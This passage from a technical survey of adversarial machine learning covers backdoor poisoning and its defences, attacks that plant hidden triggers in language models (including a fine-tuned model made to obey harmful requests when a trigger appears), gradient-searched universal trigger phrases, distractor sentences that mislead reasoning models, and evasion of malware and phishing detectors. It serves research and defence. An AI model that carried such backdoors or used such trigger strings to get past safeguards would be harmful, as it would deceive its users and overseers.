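Defenders can also look for a backdoor in the network's internal activity instead of the image. Some methods split a layer's activity into the features that correct answers rely on and the remainder, then check whether the remainder leads to a single label. *BAN* (2024) reports that backdoor features stand out more clearly in networks with WaNet triggers than in those with BadNets patches, so a trigger that is hard to find in the image can be easier to detect this way.

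### Removing outliers from the training data

A defender who has the training data can try to find and delete the poisoned examples, which Vassilev and colleagues call data sanitisation. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes one such method. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records its internal activity for each training example, and sorts the examples into clusters. Poisoned examples should form their own cluster, because the network arrives at their label in a different way. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activity varies most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it.

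Both methods assume that poisoned examples can be told apart from clean ones, though neither assumes a particular trigger shape. When the trigger is a patch, a few neurons often respond only to it, as Gu and colleagues saw in their road sign networks. Nguyen and Tran found that 5,000 clean pictures and 1,172 warped ones overlapped completely along the direction that the spectral method uses. They suggest that the warp does not depend on a few dominant neurons.

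Sanitisation also works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data. Poisoning more examples makes the backdoor more reliable but easier to detect. Severi and colleagues found both methods ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

A defender who lacks the training data and has no particular reason to suspect the network can still test inputs as they arrive. One method, STRIP, blends each input with other images and flags it if the network's prediction stays the same, since a patch trigger usually survives the blending. Blending destroys a warp trigger, so the poisoned network's predictions vary as a clean network's would.

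### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that these failures have a common cause. Triggers and natural features, including the non-robust ones that Ilyas and colleagues studied, are both patterns that predict a label in the training data. Without further assumptions, a defender cannot tell which patterns someone planted.

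Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other pictures as "cat" when they contained a hat. A defender who finds cats in hats in a data set cannot know whether an attacker added the hats or some owners dressed up their cats. Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. Adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer".

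The argument concerns a defender who has only the data. Other information, such as a record of who supplied each picture, can reveal which pictures are poisoned. Without it, a defender must assume something about the attack or about clean data, and an attacker can violate that assumption. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, clustering assumes that poisoned examples are separable from clean ones, and ISPL assumes that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones. A well-made clean-label attack can violate ISPL's assumption.

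Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure strength by how much a model's answers change when the training set gains one more example with the feature:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average margin on examples with the feature, for models trained on exactly k other examples with it. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and for a poisoned example the "correct" label is the one in the training data. Suppose the average margin on pictures with a red square and the attacker's label is −4 for models trained on no such pictures and +2 for models trained on 100 of them. The average strength over that range is 6/100 = 0.06 per picture.

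The assumption follows partly from the attacker's goal. The trigger should do nothing in a model trained without poisoned examples and work well in one trained with all of them, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature with equally many examples were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason to flag the planted one instead. Their reasoning is consistent, but a weaker planted trigger can still harm the model's owner.

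To find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like, they proceed as follows:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each training image, fit one weight for every other image, so that adding up the weights of the images in a training set predicts the margin on this one.
3. Arrange the weights in a table. Poisoned images raise one another's margins, so their rows and columns cross in a block with a large sum.
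4. Search for blocks with the largest sums, starting 1,000 times from random guesses for each of ten block sizes.
5. Remove the 10% of images that appear most often in the blocks found, with smaller blocks counting for more, and train a new network on the rest.

If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the weights predict accurately, the block with the largest sum contains exactly the poisoned images. Finding that block is computationally very hard, so step 4 uses an approximate search that lacks this guarantee.

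Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned. The table gives attack success rates for four of them.

| Poisoned data | No defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, changed labels | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 5%, changed labels | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
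| 5%, correct labels, pictures also perturbed | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 10%, correct labels, no perturbation | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

Across all eight settings, the new method kept the attack success rate between 0.8% and 3.6%. ISPL was slightly better in six settings and much worse in the other two, where the attacker used correct labels without perturbing the pictures. The new method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 1.6 to 3.3 points. It also requires more computation, since training the 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors for each setting.

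The assumption initially failed in the table's second setting. Random halves of that data set contained so many triggers that one more made no difference, which left the measured strength close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, but a defender would not know beforehand how large the subsets should be.

All the triggers in these tests were small and fixed: a black pixel, a black square, or a combination of three small marks. The method doesn't depend on the trigger's shape, and a warp that goes from having no effect to succeeding 99% of the time should count as a strong feature. The method may therefore work for functional triggers too, though Khaddaj and colleagues did not test this. It also needs the training data, so it cannot help a customer who receives only a finished network, as in Nguyen and Tran's attack.

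### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for language models, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers usually report poisoning as a share, though, which suggests that attacks get harder as data sets grow.

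They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, a fixed trigger phrase, and several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack.

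With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, well below the 0.001% that Vassilev mentions.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to obey harmful requests only when they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

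The experiments are limited because the largest model was small by current standards and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive later safety training.

Souly and colleagues used a fixed trigger, the textual equivalent of the BadNets patch. Other researchers have used a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger, which is closer to warping, and a constant number of poisoned documents may not be enough for such triggers. If it is enough, outlier removal will become harder as data sets grow, because the poisoned share shrinks while the attack stays as strong. Souly and colleagues leave defences to later work but warn that filtering the data may not be enough.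 They cite an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned a secret response that never appeared in its training text.

In the NIST taxonomy, BadNets, WaNet and the attacks of Souly and colleagues are backdoor poisoning attacks (NISTAML.023), and the reflection attack is a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021). The reflection and warping triggers also count as functional attacks.

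## The same added text or bytes for every input: language models and malware detectors

The trigger phrases that Souly and colleagues studied work because someone planted them in the training data. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found phrases that mislead language models nobody has tampered with. The attacker puts the same few words in front of every input, just as a universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every picture. Other researchers have misled mathematical reasoning models with irrelevant sentences, and a commercial malware detector with text from a video game. The best evidence of what real criminals do comes from phishing pages, where they used much simpler methods than these.

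### Searching for words with a gradient

An attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount and follow the gradient in small steps. Words do not allow this, because there is no word a small step away from "the". But a language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding before it does anything else, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Wallace and colleagues used this gradient to guess which whole word to swap in:

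1. Choose a length for the phrase and fill it with a neutral word, such as "the the the".
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of inputs, for example positive film reviews. Compute the average loss for the label the attacker wants, here "negative".
3. At each position, estimate how the loss would change if another word took the place of the current one: estimated change = (e′ − e) · ∇L. Here e is the current word's embedding, e′ is the new word's, and ∇L is the average gradient over the batch.
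4. Take the 20 to 100 words with the lowest estimates, insert each one, and keep the word that gives the lowest measured loss.
5. Move to the next position, and repeat with new batches until the phrase stops improving.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with the current word at (0.2, 0.1) and a gradient of (−2, 1). For a word at (0.9, −0.3), the estimate is 0.7 × (−2) + (−0.4) × 1 = −1.8. For a word at (0.5, 0.4), it is −0.3, so the first word looks better. The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between two words that may be far apart, so step 4 measures the loss. But scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes less computing than running the model once.

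When attacking models that answer questions about a text, Wallace and colleagues kept the five best partial phrases at each position instead of one. This made the phrases much more effective, but the same change made little difference against classifiers.

Searching for the phrase requires full access to a model, but anyone who has seen the finished phrase can paste it into a text without any access to the model.

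### How far accuracy fell

The first targets were models that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues excluded words with an obvious emotional meaning, such as "amazing", from the search. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with one added word and 13% with ten.

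Adding one word did even more damage in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The attackers added the word to the start of the second sentence. They used the gradients of the first two models in the table to search for the word, and did not use the third model, which has different embeddings.

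| True relation | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Decomposable Attention with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Neutral | None | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

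Some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct. A sentence that starts with "nobody" can reasonably be read as a denial, and "sad", another word that worked as an attack, adds a detail that the first sentence may not support. Wallace and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered pairs again. The film review results do not have this problem, since "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion of a film.

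In reading comprehension, a model picks the answer to a question out of a paragraph. The attackers chose a false answer in advance, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where", and searched for words to put around it. With "new york" alone in front of the paragraph, the model gave exactly this answer to 16.9% of "where" questions, and the surrounding words raised this to 46.7%. For "why" questions, the surrounding words raised the success rate from 0.6% to 31.6%.

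The phrases were partly tuned to the model used to find them. One "where" phrase succeeded 30.7% of the time on another model. The team deleted words from it, querying that model to see which deletions helped, and the shorter phrase succeeded 51.3% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a 2019 language model that continues a given text. They looked for six word pieces that would make it write racist text whatever the user typed next. Of 100 samples they read, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The same six pieces produced such statements in 58 of 100 samples from a version of GPT-2 with about three times as many parameters.

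### Words that go with a label in the training data

For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues traced the weakness to the training data. They measured how strongly each word in the second sentences went with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

If a third of all pairs are contradictions and 90% of the pairs containing a certain word are contradictions, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.0. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of zero.

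They then looked up the words their search had found. All ten words that pushed models towards "contradiction" ranked in the top 3% for that label, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten words for "neutral" ranked in the top 2% for that label. For "entailment", only five of ten ranked in the top 5%, and the attacks towards this label mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models choose "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, an overlap that one fixed word cannot increase for every pair.

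The reverse test is stronger evidence. Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and added the words most strongly associated with the label "contradiction". Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8%, respectively. An attacker could find such words by counting words in the training data. As in the example with 10,000 features, the attack needs no gradient, because the model has learned a regularity that anyone can measure.

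Word counts explain much less in reading comprehension. "Because" is the word most strongly associated with answers to "why" questions, but phrases built from such words did only slightly better than the false answer alone, and shuffling the words of the "why" phrase cut its average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7%. The models also relied on the type of answer. When Wallace and colleagues reduced each question to its first word, the phrases succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question. The phrase for GPT-2 was nonsense, and they do not explain it.

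A reader would notice most of these phrases. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, made them more natural by restricting the parts of speech and penalising improbable wording. Their phrases still cut accuracy on film reviews to 4% or 12%, depending on the direction of the attack. Training a model on such phrases raised its accuracy on attacked reviews from 12% to only 48%.

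Vassilev and colleagues report that fixed strings can also make chat models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, and that such strings can transfer between models.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would make such models fail on any mathematics problem without changing the problem itself. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the team searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the developer of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1:

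1. They collected 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong, leaving 1,618.
2. GPT-4o added text before or after each problem and revised it for up to 20 rounds. Another model compared V3's answers with the correct ones. This produced wrong answers on 574 problems, or 35%.
3. They gave the 574 altered problems to R1, which got 114 wrong, or 20%.
4. They checked R1's failures by hand. About 60% of the altered problems had kept their meaning, and in about 80% of those R1's answer was really wrong. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures.
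5. They picked out additions that did not depend on the particular problem.

The three remaining sentences were advice to save at least 20% of earnings for future investments, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The first sentence, the advice about saving, can be relevant to a problem about money. In one problem, a shopkeeper spends $25,000 on opening a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the money in ten months. The monthly revenue is 2,500 + 1,500 = $4,000. With the saving advice added, the model answered $4,625, which would be right if a fifth of the monthly profit had to go into savings, since 2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625. The model seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem. The question about 175 is a misleading hint, and only the remark about cats is irrelevant to the task.

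The team tested the sentences on 225 new problems from nine sources. The table shows how many times higher the error rate was with each sentence than without it. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's answers.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Around 175" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| At least one of the three succeeds | 3.0 | 2.83 |

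In Rajeev and colleagues' table, the remark about cats left R1's error rate unchanged and raised the smaller model's by about a quarter. These results do not support the claim in their summary that the remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The last row corresponds to error rates of 4.5% for R1, up from 1.5%, and 8.0% for the smaller model, up from about 2.8%. In that row, a problem counts as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the attacker three attempts. Even with no added text, a model that errs at random 1.5% of the time would make at least one mistake in three attempts on 4.4% of problems, and one that errs 2.8% of the time would do so on 8.2%. Both figures are close to the measured rates. This calculation assumes that the baseline is an average over its ten runs per problem and that errors are independent. Real errors cluster on hard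 problems, so chance would probably account for less. The results for single sentences are more reliable evidence, and they show at most a doubling. The counts are also small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is about three and 4.5% is about ten.

The added sentences also made answers longer, and so slower and more expensive to generate. R1's answers were more than 1.5 times their original length in 28.0% of cases and more than four times in 4.8%. For the smaller model, these rates were 42.2% and 15.3%. Answers from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini exceeded 1.5 times their original length in 26.4% and 16.8% of cases, respectively. Some of these cases would occur without an added sentence, because answer length varies from run to run.

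The team checked only R1 and the smaller model for wrong answers, and measured only response length for o1 and o3-mini. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the study doesn't show whether current models still fail. R1 failed on a fifth of the altered problems that had misled V3, and the smaller model failed on half of them, so better models may be harder to mislead with such sentences.

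### Video game strings in malware

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber carried out a similar attack on a product in use, BlackBerry's CylancePROTECT antivirus, which used machine learning to decide whether a file was malicious. They took strings from a video game's file and appended them to malicious programs. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reports that the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered programs and all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019. Skylight called the method a "universal bypass".

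A program can carry text that it never uses and still run as before, but a detector that judges a file by its contents may count that text as evidence that the file is a game. As in the attack on film reviews, the added words outweigh the original content. Because nobody reads the file, malware writers have more freedom than someone who alters a picture or a review. They can add as much as they like, provided that the program still works.

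This is direct evidence that one prepared addition could defeat a detector in commercial use. It was a demonstration by researchers, though, and doesn't show that criminals have used the method. The result also covers only the detector's verdict on a file. Many organisations have further defences, such as software that watches what a program does, and these may still catch a file that the detector passes.

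Knowledge of the model may matter less in this field than in image attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the attack uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidates. The paper notes the argument that real attackers do not compute gradients, and assumes that such attackers would run much the same search with random changes instead of gradient-guided ones.

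### What phishers did to a deployed detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for adversarial attacks outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning detector of phishing pages, which imitate the websites of banks, shops and email providers to steal passwords.

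*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains how a commercial detector of this kind works. It compares the appearance of a page with stored pages of well-known brands. A page that closely resembles a brand's website without being one counts as phishing, and a page that resembles none counts as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for human experts, and users can still open them in the meantime. So an attacker only needs to weaken a fake page's resemblance to the brand until the page falls into this middle group.

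The detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Of the 4,600 pages examined, 100, or about 2%, were adversarial examples. The phishers used tricks that are decades old, such as blurring a company's logo. The great majority of the other pages were unlike anything in the training data, so the detector had more trouble with new designs than with deliberate evasion.

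The study shows that crude changes get past a modern detector, and that people who run such detectors encounter them in practice. It cannot show that nobody computes gradients, for two reasons. First, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would miss any page altered so well that the detector confidently classified it as harmless. Second, it is hard to prove from a finished page how someone made it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the second point, and write that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can yet prove it. It is also hard to tell whether a change was deliberate, since a phisher may have blurred a logo to fool a detector or may just have copied a bad image.

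A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most of the participants, including experts in information technology, while others were easy to recognise.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people recognize altered and unaltered phishing pages. Its 470 participants were told that the study was about phishing, and each judged 15 screenshots. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among legitimate ones. The other half saw pages altered in the laboratory to evade a detector, along with some of the 100 real evasive pages from the earlier study. Three of the four laboratory changes, such as a new background image, deceived people about as often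 as unaltered phishing did. The fourth, added typing errors, was easier to notice. The real evasive pages were also easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages, so these phishers evaded the detector with less convincing pages.

Visible changes are also effective in larger tests. Ji et al. (2024) tested six detectors, which compare the appearance of pages, on more than 450,000 real phishing sites. The detectors performed 20.7% worse than on the data sets their designers had chosen. Ji et al. also made over 7,000 altered pages using 14 kinds of visible change, which did the most harm to detectors that look for logos.

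### Why attackers might prefer simple methods

Apruzzese and colleagues explain their findings by the attacker's costs. A criminal chooses the cheapest method that works, and most research measures cost by the number of queries. They checked this measure against a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A method that saves queries can therefore take more working time, which may be the larger expense for a criminal.

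Deployed systems also give attackers little feedback. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the response is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer cannot easily tell which change helped. Query attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, assume a model that returns an answer, and often its probabilities, after every attempt.

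Academic research has mostly studied other situations. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

The cost argument is weaker for attacks that work on every input. Finding a phrase like Wallace and colleagues' takes expertise and access to a model, but the attacker only has to do this once and can then give the phrase to people with neither. Skylight's strings worked on hundreds of programs. But defenders who learn of such a string can look for it in every file, so it may not stay useful for long. A practitioner whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote makes a related point, that the costly part of an attack is the engineering needed to produce varied attacks with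 "no obvious watermarks".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Outsiders cannot see such a detector's parameters and have no easy way to query it. The features it measures also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one independently. The paper cites the view that the most practical attacks are blind changes that need neither a model nor queries. This supports the argument about the resources an attack needs for intrusion detection, but not for language models, whose developers sell query access to anyone and sometimes publish the parameters.

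In the NIST taxonomy, Wallace and colleagues' phrases for attacking classifiers are functional attacks and white-box evasion (NISTAML.022). The sentences added to mathematics problems are closest to direct prompting attacks on generative systems (NISTAML.018). Altering malware and phishing pages is evasion of predictive systems, and it counts as black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) when the attacker has no inside knowledge of the detector.

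## How training-based defences hold up against other kinds of change

In adversarial training, the developer chooses which changes the model will learn to resist, but attackers can use others. In the ReColorAdv tests, a network trained against small additive changes resisted them far better than changes that moved pixels. Researchers have since measured this gap for many more kinds of change, and some have tried to close it by training against a broader set.

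### An attack inside the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss, E for the average over the data, and S for the set of changes that the developer allows, such as every δ with an ℓ∞ size of at most 8/255. The inner problem is the attacker's search for the allowed change with the highest loss. The outer problem is the developer's, who adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed inputs. In practice, training goes back and forth between the two:

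1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random change to each.
2. Run about ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image to raise the loss.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Go on to the next batch.

With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel value that starts unchanged and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. The remaining steps matter for values whose best direction changes as the rest of the image changes.

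The inner search climbs the gradient of the loss, which has many separate peaks, so it could easily stop at a low one and leave the network training against weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were almost equal. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better, so a network that withstands this search should withstand all such attackers.

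Within the ℓ∞ limit, the conjecture has held up fairly well. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their own strongest attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, later listed it at 44.0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. But the "wide range of attacks" that Mądry and colleagues hoped to cover are all ways of searching the same set S of allowed changes. Their formula gives no guarantee about changes outside S, and they left broader measures of similarity to later work.

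### Costs in computation and accuracy

With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The network also has to be larger, because a boundary that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

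The loss of accuracy is harder to see, because papers on robust networks seldom report how an ordinary network of the same design performs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides the missing figures for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The third column of the table gives the average loss of accuracy on ordinary images, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The next two columns describe the most robust network in each group.

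| Data set and limit | Networks | Average loss | Most robust network, ordinary images | Most robust network, AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

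For about half of the networks, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used the figure for a similar design instead. Among the networks with exact matches, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points, so using substitutes probably overstates the loss on CIFAR-100.

Whether adversarial training is worth the accuracy it loses on clean images depends on how often attacks occur. On ImageNet, the 30 networks average 46.7% accuracy under attack. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7) = 15% of inputs. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%.

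### Eight attacks kept out of training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, since expanded) presents an ImageNet benchmark for attacks that the developer did not foresee. The developer may train on anything except the test attacks and may not hide the network's gradients. The attacker has full access to the network.

Every attack in the benchmark has the form x′ = A(x, δ), where A is a fixed way of altering a picture and δ is a list of numbers that control it. The attacker uses projected gradient descent on δ instead of on the pixels, and a limit on the size of δ keeps the change moderate. Of the 19 attacks in the collection, 18 were new. Eight form the core of the benchmark:

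- JPEG changes the picture's compressed code.
- Elastic warps the picture smoothly, as StAdv does.
- Wood lays a pattern of rings over it, like the grain of a plank.
- Glitch greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons.
- Pixel makes blocks of the picture coarser.
- Snow adds snowflakes and adjusts the brightness of each.
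- Gabor covers the picture with a striped noise texture.

The score, unforeseen adversarial accuracy (UA2), is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues set each attack to medium strength and checked with human viewers that the pictures remained recognisable. The table gives UA2, accuracy under three of the eight attacks, and accuracy under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack of 4/255.

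| Network and training | Ordinary images | ℓ∞ attack | UA2 | JPEG | Wood | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, against ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 23.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, against ℓ2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, against ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 47.2% | 8.1% |
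| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 39.7% | 46.2% |

Adversarial training provides weak protection against other attacks. It raised ResNet-50's score against them from 1.6% to between 10% and 14%, but lowered its score on ordinary images by 20 points or more. It helped a good deal against the Wood attack and hardly at all against Kaleidoscope.

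Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because it beat ℓ∞ training by an average of 3.9 points across eight attacks. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. On the other seven, the ℓ∞ network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2 network 10.2%.

The last two rows are more surprising. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no resistance to the ℓ∞ attack but scores almost twice as high on unforeseen attacks as the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. DINOv2, the best network on the benchmark, was trained on a very large collection of images without labels or adversarial training. So a high ℓ∞ score is not necessary for resisting unforeseen attacks, and it does not predict that resistance well. These networks also differ in size and training data, so it is hard to attribute the results to any one factor.

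UA2 also overstates the robustness of every network in the table, because it averages accuracy over eight attacks, while a real attacker would pick the one that works. ViT-base would keep 8.1% accuracy against an attacker limited to Kaleidoscope, and at most that against one who could choose any of the eight attacks for each image.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks at a range of strengths. They scored each network relative to networks trained against the test attack, which count as 100. As the limit in ℓ∞ training rose from 4 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Kaufmann and colleagues saw no such fall, but they stopped at a limit of 8, where the decline in the earlier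 experiments had barely begun. Kang and colleagues' best average was 50.7, from ℓ2 training, about half of what training against each attack would have achieved.

Some additions to adversarial training improve accuracy on both attacked and ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which blends training pictures with patterned images, to ℓ∞ training at 4/255. This raised the UA2 score from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% on UA2.

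### Training against a measure of visual similarity

Laidlaw and colleagues, whose viewer tests showed how visible ReColorAdv is, tried to cover unforeseen attacks by choosing a much larger set S. Ideally it would contain every change that people fail to notice. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

where φ(x) lists a neural network's internal responses to the picture x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. Their perceptual adversarial training (PAT) allows any altered picture x′ within a set distance of the original. The reasoning is that attacks which people notice equally often can differ enormously in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size, so a limit wide enough to include them all would ruin the network. Their LPIPS distances are much closer together.

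This set has no simple shape, so pulling a picture back inside it is difficult. The strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues devised, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero while the picture stays within distance ε of the original and grows once it leaves. The attacker adjusts λ until the result is both damaging and close enough. Training used a faster version that skips this adjustment and sometimes overshoots the limit.

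They tested ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. After ordinary training, a network classified 89.1% of unaltered pictures correctly but never more than 2.4% under attack. The table shows the results of other kinds of training. "All five" is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under all five attacks listed before it.

| Training | Ordinary images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Moved pixels | Recoloured | All five | LPA |
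|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
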